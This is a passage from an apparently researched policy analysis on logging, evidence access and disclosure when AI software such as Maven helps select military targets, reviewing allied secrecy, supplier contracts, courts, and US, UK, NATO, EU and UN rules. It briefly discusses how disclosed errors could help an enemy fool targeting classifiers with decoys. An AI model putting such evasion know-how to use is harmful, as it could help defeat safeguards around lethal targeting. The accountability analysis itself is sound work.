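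A force may worry that outside searches will slow a live system or leak its contents. Letting investigators search a read-only copy on a separate machine avoids the slowdown. Logging their searches discourages leaks, provided that the unit under investigation cannot see the log and learn what they suspect.

Investigators also need people who can use the records. In the baker's case, they need specialists who can search the database, replay version 4.2 of the classifier and date satellite images. But Air Force Times, citing Politico, reported that the Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. If that person spent ten minutes on each of the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran, the work would take about 270 eight-hour days.

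That person might not know which strikes involved AI. A US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had contributed to particular air strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). If so, an investigator cannot examine what the software did in those strikes. Every strike file should have a field naming any software that contributed to the strike.

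### Evidence that belongs to an ally

In a coalition, one state may supply the image, another the software and a third the aircraft. By custom, the state that produced a piece of intelligence decides who else may see it, a rule known as originator control. The state whose pilot dropped the bomb may therefore owe a family an investigation but not be allowed to read or release the evidence.

| What a partner supplies | Who normally has to release it | What the striking state should keep |
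|---|---|---|
| Images and reports about the target | The state that collected them | The version it received, their dates, and any questions it asked |
| Civilian harm estimate | The state that calculated it | The result, the method and the age of the data |
| Software labels and rankings | The state that runs the platform | What its own staff saw, and the software version |
| Video from another state's aircraft | That state | A copy, or a request for one made on the day |
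| Post-strike assessment | The command that made it | The assessment, and its own separate one |

In the war against Islamic State, the United States and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) chose targets and passed them to other countries to bomb. The Dutch could not check the American information on Hawija, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025).

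Getting American evidence afterwards was also difficult. Sorgdrager's commission spent more than a year arranging talks with the Pentagon and Central Command, which cancelled a planned visit at the last moment and spoke to the commission by video link. The United States had given the Dutch ministry an uncensored copy of its first assessment of civilian casualties, but only a partly blacked-out summary of the fuller inquiry that followed. In 2020 the United States released a version of that inquiry under its Freedom of Information Act. It was also partly blacked out, but it had a longer summary and 24 annexes, so the public could read more of the inquiry than the Dutch government had received through official channels.

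An ally can also keep a state from learning that it has anything to investigate. In March 2016 Dutch aircraft bombed a building at the University of Mosul, relying on seven-week-old American intelligence. Just Security's *The Netherlands Sets New Path for Investigating Evidence of Civilian Harm* explains that Airwars reported possible civilian deaths to the US military in 2017. Central Command rated the report "non-credible" for lack of information, and the Netherlands did not learn of the report until journalists published the story in 2023. Dutch investigators then visited the site and interviewed witnesses. In March 2026 the ministry acknowledged that the strike had killed seven civilians, but Central Command has kept its "non-credible" rating.

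Courts may be unable to force an ally to release evidence. Abu Zubaydah, whom the CIA held in a secret prison in Poland, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a Polish criminal investigation. In 2022 the US Supreme Court ruled that the American government could block his request on the grounds of state secrecy.

The state that carried out the strike still has to answer for it. The Dutch state lost in *Chora* because it could not explain why its commander had considered a home a military target, and nothing in the judgment suggests that it would have been enough to say an ally knew the reason.

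The Dutch inquiry into the Mosul strike recommended that partners agree to always tell the Netherlands directly about any report that its weapons may have killed civilians. The ministry also plans letters of intent with the countries it usually fights alongside. These are sensible steps, but a powerful ally can ignore a letter of intent. A smaller state has more influence before an attack, when it can still refuse to fly. It could demand a file on every target that lists at least the sources and their dates, the reason for the attack, the harm estimate and the software used, and keep its own copy.

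In April 2025, NATO signed a deal to buy the Maven software (NDTV, *When Death Strikes 900 Times In 12 Hours*, 2026). If a Dutch analyst approves a target on a platform that another state administers, the log of what she opened may be on that state's server. NATO members should agree in advance that each country can export and keep the log entries its own staff created.

### What suppliers know, and what contracts should require

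Software from several companies may contribute to one target nomination. Scientific American reported that Anthropic's Claude became available in late 2024 on a Palantir platform cleared for information up to "secret". The military, Palantir and Anthropic may therefore each hold different records.

Both companies have pointed to the military when asked who is responsible for strikes. In a BBC interview that MyJoyOnline republished, the head of Palantir's British business said that militaries decide how to use AI targeting tools. On Minab, Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

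In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of the Minab strike that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said that a human makes the final decision and that he thought this principle "was obeyed here". The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) points out that the two statements are hard to reconcile. Amodei could know that the military's rules required a human decision, but without the records he could not know how anyone had applied them to the school.

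A supplier may not know what its models do once a military deploys them. In an April court filing, Anthropic said it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon deploys them and no technical means of shutting them down, Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026). The company had a reason to stress this, because it was contesting the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. But the Pentagon does not want suppliers to have that access either. It argued that Anthropic's continued access to its warfighting systems would be an unacceptable risk, according to The News International. In September a federal appeals court upheld the label and accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026).

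A supplier would be a poor keeper of strike logs in any case, because the investigation might find its software at fault. Logs of particular strikes belong with the force and an independent inspectorate. The supplier should keep the records that only it has, and the contract should require it to:

- record every version it delivers, with the date, a fingerprint and a list of what changed;
- keep its test results, including failures and the conditions it did not test;
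- keep every warning and recommended setting it gave the force;
- report any fault that another customer finds, with the date it learned of the fault;
- provide cleared engineers to help investigators run the software, without needing the unit's permission;
- let the force archive each retired version, even after the contract ends or the supplier goes bankrupt.

Archiving the model may meet the most resistance from suppliers, because it may be a company's most valuable asset. But a model that runs on a classified network is already on machines the supplier doesn't control. Archiving it there for investigations adds little risk, and the contract can forbid any other use.

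Sari and Evans (2026) explain in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict* why a government has to set such terms itself. A company is not obliged to ensure that its products comply with the law of armed conflict, but the state may deploy only systems that do. Sari and Evans warn that a ministry that explains its legal requirements too late may have to choose between an expensive redesign and the risk of breaking the law. Their argument is about compliance in general, but it also applies to logging, since it is harder to add missing records to a finished platform than to specify them at the start. Britain has an opportunity to specify them early in its partnership with Palantir, which could involve up to £750 million of investment.

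### How courts examine secret records

Article 2 does not give relatives an automatic right to see an investigation file while the inquiry continues. In *Ramsahai and Others v. the Netherlands* (2007), about a fatal police shooting, the European Court of Human Rights held that disclosure could harm other people or other investigations, and that the family could get the necessary access at a later stage.

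National courts handle secret evidence in two main ways. They can exclude it or read it in a closed hearing without the family. Exclusion treats both sides equally, since neither may rely on the evidence, but it may leave the main question unanswered. After Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer, died of polonium poisoning in London in 2006, the judge acting as coroner could not use secret British government documents about Russia's possible role. The government replaced the inquest with a public inquiry under the same judge, who could read the documents in closed sessions. In 2016 he concluded that the Russian state was responsible, relying partly on evidence that Litvinenko's widow never saw.

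A closed hearing may miss facts that the family knows and the state does not. In the baker's case, the force's file alone would show a judge launchers in the yard and an analyst's note that matched them. The baker's relatives could tell the court that the armed group had left in 2024, but only if someone told them that the force had relied on an older picture. A security-cleared advocate cannot supply that fact without hearing it from them. The advocate may also need a technical expert, since few lawyers can tell from a log whether a replay was exact.

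Courts can solve part of this problem by ordering a summary of the secret material. Under *A. and Others*, a detainee must be told enough to answer the allegations against him. That ruling concerned detention, so applying it to relatives of someone killed in a strike is an inference. But the relatives need the same kind of detail to challenge the state's account.

The European Court of Human Rights does not accept classification alone as a sufficient reason for a state to withhold a document from it. In *Janowiec and Others v. Russia* (2013), about the Soviet massacre of Polish prisoners at Katyn in 1940, Russia refused to supply its classified decision to close the investigation. The Court found a breach of the duty to cooperate under Article 38, partly because Russian judges had never seriously examined why the decision was still secret. In *Al Nashiri v. Poland* (2014), about a CIA prisoner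 held in Poland, the Court offered to keep documents confidential, but Poland still withheld them. The Court again found a breach and drew inferences from the refusal.

A state that refuses to hand over a targeting log would need to justify withholding particular contents of the log. Its national courts should have tested that argument, and it should be willing to show the log to the European Court in confidence. A general claim that military AI is secret would probably fail.

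### What families can obtain in practice

Many families never reach a court. In Hawija, the Dutch defence minister apologised to about 100 residents in January 2026, more than ten years after the bombing. Minab's families are still waiting for the American findings. According to Amnesty International USA, the US Senate's armed services committee approved a bill in June that would limit the defence secretary's travel funds until he releases the findings.

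Outsiders do much of the work that starts an inquiry. Airwars says its referrals prompted more than 70% of the US-led coalition's investigations into alleged civilian harm. Its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) describes how it also documented the names and ages of those killed at the Minab school. A force therefore needs a way for relatives, journalists and aid groups to report a death in their own language. Everyone who reports a death should receive a case number, a decision by a stated date and a way to contest that decision. Each report of a death should also trigger the deletion hold.

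Shi and DiFranzo say that someone harmed by an AI agent needs to know what the system did to them, on whose authority, which organisation is responsible and how to seek a correction. Only one of the 63 documents they examined clearly described a way to challenge an action. Their study concerns civilian agents, but a family in Minab would need answers to the same questions.

### Disclosure in layers

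Shi and DiFranzo also argue that one record rarely suits every reader. They recommend separate views for different roles, all linked to the same action number and source record. For the baker's building, the scheme could have four layers.

| Who can see it | What it contains for this strike |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The force responsible, the date and place, the number of dead, whether software proposed the target, and the state of the investigation |
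| The family and its lawyer | The force took the building for a launcher workshop. It relied on a picture about three years old although it had a newer one. It expected no deaths. The family can challenge the findings at a named office. |
| A security-cleared advocate | The picture without sensor details, the label and scores, the review times, the legal advice and the commander's reasons |
| Independent investigators and judges | The whole record, including the model, threshold, sources and files of similar strikes |

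The family needs a way to check that its version matches the original. Software can add a different long random number to the contents of each field, calculate a fingerprint of the result, and include the fingerprints in the strike's log entry. When the force releases the picture's date, it also releases that field's random number, so the family's lawyer can recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the one in the log. Without the random number, an enemy could uncover a hidden date by fingerprinting every day of the past ten years, only about 3,650 attempts, and looking for a match.

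A defence ministry has serious reasons to resist even a limited release. A summary might expose an informant if only one person could have known a detail in it. The exact time of an image could reveal when a satellite passes overhead. The most difficult objection is that disclosing mistakes shows an enemy how to deceive the software. If a family learns that a model mistook irrigation pipes for rockets, fighters who hear of it could put pipes on lorries as decoys or disguise rockets as farm equipment. An enemy could also compare hundreds of harmless-looking summaries and work out which behaviour the system flags.

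These objections hardly apply to the fourth layer. Showing the records to a cleared judge in a secure room does not show them to the enemy, and although the judge may leak them, so may any analyst who already uses the system. The objections are stronger for the other layers, so records released there should leave out details that would help someone evade the system. The family can learn that the picture was about three years old without learning its exact time or the threshold. In the lorry case, the force can fix the fault before it publishes the cause, and meanwhile tell the family that its analysts mistook farm equipment for weapons.

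The Dutch ministry's decisions about the Hawija footage show that officials can separate harmful details from the rest. When the minister ordered a new review of the secret videos in 2025, he agreed to show one close-up video of the attack after staff removed the operational data. He withheld a wider view because it revealed too much about how F-16s operate, and allied countries still fly them. He also released the footage from the morning after, which showed the destruction. But the ministry itself decided what was too sensitive, and an independent reviewer should be able to test such decisions. Every withheld field should also have a date for another review, since information about an old satellite pass or a replaced model becomes less sensitive over time.

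The scheme cannot satisfy every family. If the force attacked a house because of what one informant said, even a short summary could lead to that person's death. An independent judge would have to read the report, question the officer who relied on it and decide whether the family can safely learn more than the conclusion.

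## What current rules on military AI require to be recorded

The rules on military AI in the United States, Britain and NATO are meant to ensure that people can understand and check the systems they use. But none of them specifies what a force must record when software proposes a target, sets how long the records must be kept, or gives outside investigators a right to read them. The European Union's AI Act comes much closer to doing this, but it exempts armed forces.

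### The United States

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which requires AI to be "traceable". Staff must have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how engineers developed it and how it operates, including "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". The principle mainly concerns understanding the system rather than tracing a particular output to its causes. In the baker's case, a force could satisfy it with good records of how engineers built and tested version 4.2 of the classifier, even if nobody could find out what Analyst A opened on 7 June.

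Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, applies the principles to weapons with autonomous functions. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve some types before development and again before fielding. These steps produce documents that an investigator would want, such as test results and the grounds for approval. But the directive doesn't require weapons to log what they detect, or units to keep such logs. It covers weapons, so it largely excludes decision-support software like Maven.

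General American law fills part of the gap. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions adequately and keep the records for periods that the National Archives approves. The Pentagon's inspector general has a statutory right to see the department's records, although the defence secretary can stop an inquiry on certain national security grounds. Neither law requires engineers to log an AI system's confidence scores, so the inspector general may have no scores to examine.

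The 2023 instruction on civilian harm is closer to what an investigator needs, because it requires commands to assess reports of harm and document the results. The action plan that preceded it also promised a department-wide data system on civilian harm. But these records begin only when someone reports or suspects harm, and staff can then preserve a log of what the analyst saw only if one already exists. The work also depends on specialists, and the Pentagon has cut most of the posts in the office that supports it and in Central Command's assessment team.

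### From principle to contract

Software records what its buyer specified, so a principle has little effect unless the contract includes it. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether Pentagon policy gives purchasing offices enough direction to put such principles into contracts. It focuses on the Software Acquisition Pathway, the department's main route for buying software. An office first writes strategies for contracting, testing, cybersecurity and support, and developers then deliver the software in short cycles.

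The researchers invented two programmes, one to buy an AI system and the other to buy conventional software. They divided each into episodes and followed these through the documents, decisions and reviews of the planning phase. At each point they judged whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no support for eight needs that matter more with AI. One of these needs was explainability and accountability, which includes records linking a model's behaviour to its data, design and use in operations.

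The rules consistently supported cybersecurity and modular delivery, but gave weak or no direction on model traceability, managing training data, when to retrain a model, and what to do when its performance declines. Supplementary guidance filled some of these gaps but left important ones. The researchers list 20 documents, ranging from binding instructions to advice, that a purchasing office may have to consult. They found the AI-specific controls scattered among the supplementary documents. Each office therefore interprets them for itself, so one might buy targeting software with a full version history while another buys a similar product without one.

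Lugo and Davis recommend a special route for AI within the existing pathway and changes to the standard planning documents. Their study compares policy texts, as they stood in November 2025, with invented programmes, so it can't show what real offices put in their contracts. Some may ask for more than the policy requires. Model traceability would give an investigator only the history of the software, so the contract would need a separate clause on logging what the analyst saw and did.

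### Britain and NATO

Britain's Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive puts into practice the ministry's 2022 ethical principles, including that people who work with an AI system should understand it and its outputs. Senior officers take responsibility for AI in their parts of the ministry, and project teams must assess ethical risks and gather evidence that a system is dependable, from planning through use. An investigator could learn from that evidence what the force knew about a classifier's errors. But the directive does not require a log of each target nomination or set a period for keeping one.

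JSP 936 is also an internal rule, so any right of access for people outside the ministry has to come from other law. A statutory inquiry such as Lord Justice Haddon-Cave's can compel people to produce documents, but that power can't restore data that someone deleted from a server years earlier.

NATO members adopted six principles for AI in 2021, including "explainability and traceability". Under this principle, they commit to making AI applications appropriately understandable, with the help of review methods, sources and procedures, and to checking them at NATO or national level. The principles are political commitments and do not list any records that must be kept.

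### What the EU requires of civilian systems

The EU's 2024 AI Act regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, including several by police and border authorities. A high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The supplier and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, and national authorities can demand access to them. The supplier must also keep the technical documentation for ten years.

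For face recognition at a distance, the Act sets a minimum log:

- the date and time when each use began and ended;
- the database that the software searched;
- the image or other input that produced a match;
- the people who verified the result.

Two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for police and border work.

When a high-risk system causes a death, the supplier must report the death to the authorities within ten days of learning of it. While investigating, the supplier must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause.

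The logging rules are not yet in force for these uses. Mahale explains that in July 2026 the EU postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. People have had a right to an explanation of certain decisions since August 2026, 16 months before the law will require the logs that could support one. The Act also doesn't require a supplier that blames one step for an outcome to record how it identified that step, although Mahale found that the choice of method can change which step is blamed.

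#### The military exemption

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI that anyone, including a private company, supplies or uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its drafters argued mainly that national security remains the responsibility of each member state and that international law is a more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. The second reason is weak for record-keeping, because humanitarian law has no rule on logging and human rights law only implies one.

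The Act's military exemption covers only systems used exclusively for military purposes, so if an army lends its checkpoint cameras to the border police, the Act applies to the police's use. In the case of the farmer whom a camera mistook for a bomb-maker, a European police force that ran his face through its own system would eventually have to keep logs, but the army that made the mistake would not.

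Repealing the EU AI Act's military exemption would not be enough, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include choosing bombing targets. Armed forces would need a separate rule. A rule on the EU's model would require an automatic log, set a minimum period for keeping it, and let an authority outside the unit demand it.

Six months would be too short a time to keep the logs, however. After the strike on the Minab school on 28 February 2026, a force could have deleted the logs on 28 August, before the UN mission reported. The EU's minimum log for face recognition also omits the score, the threshold and the next-best candidates, so it would show who confirmed the farmer's match but not how close the match was.

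A rule against changing a system before notifying an authority would be more useful. Central Command made dozens of changes to Maven after Minab, and a military version of the EU rule that covered repairs as well as tests would have required it to tell an outside authority first. But the EU rule requires only notice, so a supplier could inform the authority and overwrite the old version the next day. A military rule should require the force to archive the old version before changing it, so that engineers could repair a dangerous fault the same day without destroying the evidence of what caused the deaths.

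### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with separate protocols on arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Between 2024 and 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) drafted elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The draft does not cover decision-support systems.

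#### How traceability left the text

The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have obliged states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that might involve violations of humanitarian law. It did not mention logs or traceability, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 civil society groups, called for the return of earlier wording on traceability. A paragraph in the July 2026 draft required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to keep that paragraph, arguing that the requirements help to put into practice the ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

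Delegates argued over the paragraph at the group's last session, which began on 31 August, according to an automatic transcript, United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Mexico, Peru and Spain supported including traceability, and Spain called it one of the cornerstones of compliance with humanitarian law. Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted a qualifier such as "adequately". The British delegate said that "traceable", in technical use, means being able to reconstruct a system's life cycle, its data and the logic behind its outputs, and does not generally mean tracing a weapon back to an accountable person. She suggested keeping only explainability because the two concepts are close.

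Her definition describes much of what an investigator needs. Explainability is a poor substitute, because an explanation of a label doesn't identify which version of the model produced the label.

The most practical proposal came from Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security. Its delegate said that traceability was the least represented concept in the rest of the draft. She proposed adding to the paragraph on investigations that states should "retain records such as operational logs" sufficient to recount and review how the weapons functioned. This would have made traceability a responsibility of the state as well as a property of the weapon, and connected it to the investigation after an incident. The proposal set no retention period and used "should" rather than the stronger "must", but a state that accepted it would have found it hard to claim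 later that it was not expected to keep logs.

On 3 September the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revised draft. According to another United Nations transcript, he kept the disputed paragraph and clarified its terms. He said the paragraph on investigations now contained only the essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". Switzerland called the draft a minimum basis for moving forward and warned against diluting it.

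The group adopted a weaker text on 5 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reported that the text no longer mentioned traceability, explainability, predictability or reliability, and that Russia and the United States were among the states that had insisted on changes. Days earlier, the organisation's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had asked delegates to keep those words.

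According to Human Rights Watch, the final text also refers to humanitarian law where the draft referred to international law generally. That could matter to families, because human rights law requires inquiries into more deaths than humanitarian law does. When In den Bosch presented the report, he described its scope as "international law applicable in armed conflict" (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), which leaves some room for human rights law. He said the text still requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect, and that it still covers responsibility and accountability.

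According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated before the adoption that the text creates no new legal obligations and should not be read as requiring anyone to share source code or training data. On that reading, an investigator couldn't use the text to obtain either.

#### The November review conference

By September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules. Of these, 70 were parties to the convention, a majority of its members. Midway through the review conference in November, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

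States at the conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", leaving its legal status open, and did not open treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed in closed meetings. Most states had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. On the last night, the "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. on 21 November the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by 3.30.

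Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and he relied partly on what delegates told him in the corridors. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributed the result to American and Russian opposition. Russia said in September, according to the transcript of the United Nations preparatory meeting, that existing law fully applies to such weapons, that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. China supported developing rules by consensus. Austria argued that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would solve nothing.

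Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them outside the convention, but Britain and Russia both prefer to keep the subject within it. A separate treaty could include a duty to keep logs, because no single opponent could veto the wording, but it would not bind the United States or Russia unless they joined. Within the convention, either country could remove such a duty, as happened to traceability in September.

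### Proposals for software that proposes targets

Decision-support systems fall under a different UN process. In December 2025 the General Assembly called for informal exchanges on AI in the military domain, which took place in Geneva in June 2026. In its briefing for them, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch proposed an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states had met several conditions, including a requirement that all such systems be traceable and explainable. It also wants states to disclose immediately what part AI plays in their use of force, develop common practices for auditing and post-attack reviews, and give victims an accessible route to redress.

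*AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a paper by the campaign group Article 36, which shares its name with the treaty clause on reviewing new weapons, also calls on states to stop using AI to recommend targets until international rules exist. The group says those rules should require traceability, states should have to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and any resulting harm, and people should be able to refuse the use of their personal data in such systems.

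Disclosure would help someone like Barakat, the Syrian farm worker who did not know that Maven had detected his vehicle. Human Rights Watch also argues that a force that chooses a method leaving little time to check targets should not be able to use the lack of time as an excuse for not checking them. The same reasoning could also rule out lack of time as an excuse for not recording the checks.

Neither group lists the records it wants, and a moratorium seems unlikely while major powers are racing to adopt the technology. The Pentagon titled its January 2026 AI strategy *Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance*. A logging rule would be useful even if no state stopped using these systems. Article 36 might see a danger in such a rule, because it warns that the permissive approach in current international discussions could validate a slide towards automated violence. A detailed rule on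 logs could make AI targeting look respectable. But people have already died in strikes that such software helped to plan, and halting its use would not help investigators find out what it had shown.

### The rules and the standards of an effective investigation

The table compares each rule with the European Court of Human Rights' four standards for an effective investigation. A rule counts as supporting adequacy if investigators could use the record it requires to reconstruct a particular decision.

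| Rule or proposal | Adequacy: record of the decision | Independence: access from outside | Promptness: record kept until needed | Public scrutiny and family access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US "traceable" principle and Directive 3000.09 | Design, testing and approval, but no log of each decision | None; the inspector general's access comes from another law | No period set | None |
| US civilian harm instruction (2023) | The assessment after a report of harm, but not what the software showed | The command normally assesses its own strikes | No period set for targeting logs | Provides for acknowledging harm, but not for releasing the file |
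| UK's JSP 936 | Evidence that the system is dependable | None; a statutory inquiry can compel documents under another law | No period set for targeting logs | None for a particular strike |
| NATO principles | No specific record | None | No period set | None |
| EU AI Act, civilian high-risk uses | Automatic log, with a minimum list for face recognition | National authorities can demand the logs | At least six months, from December 2027 | Right to an explanation of some decisions |
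| EU AI Act, military uses | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| UN expert text, September 2026 | Traceability removed | None | No period set | None |
| Utrecht University's proposal | Operational logs sufficient to review how the weapon functioned | None; the state keeps the logs | No period set | None |
| Human Rights Watch and Article 36 proposals | Traceability, with no list of records | Human Rights Watch proposes auditing but names no auditor | No period set | Disclosure of AI's role; Human Rights Watch adds a route to redress |
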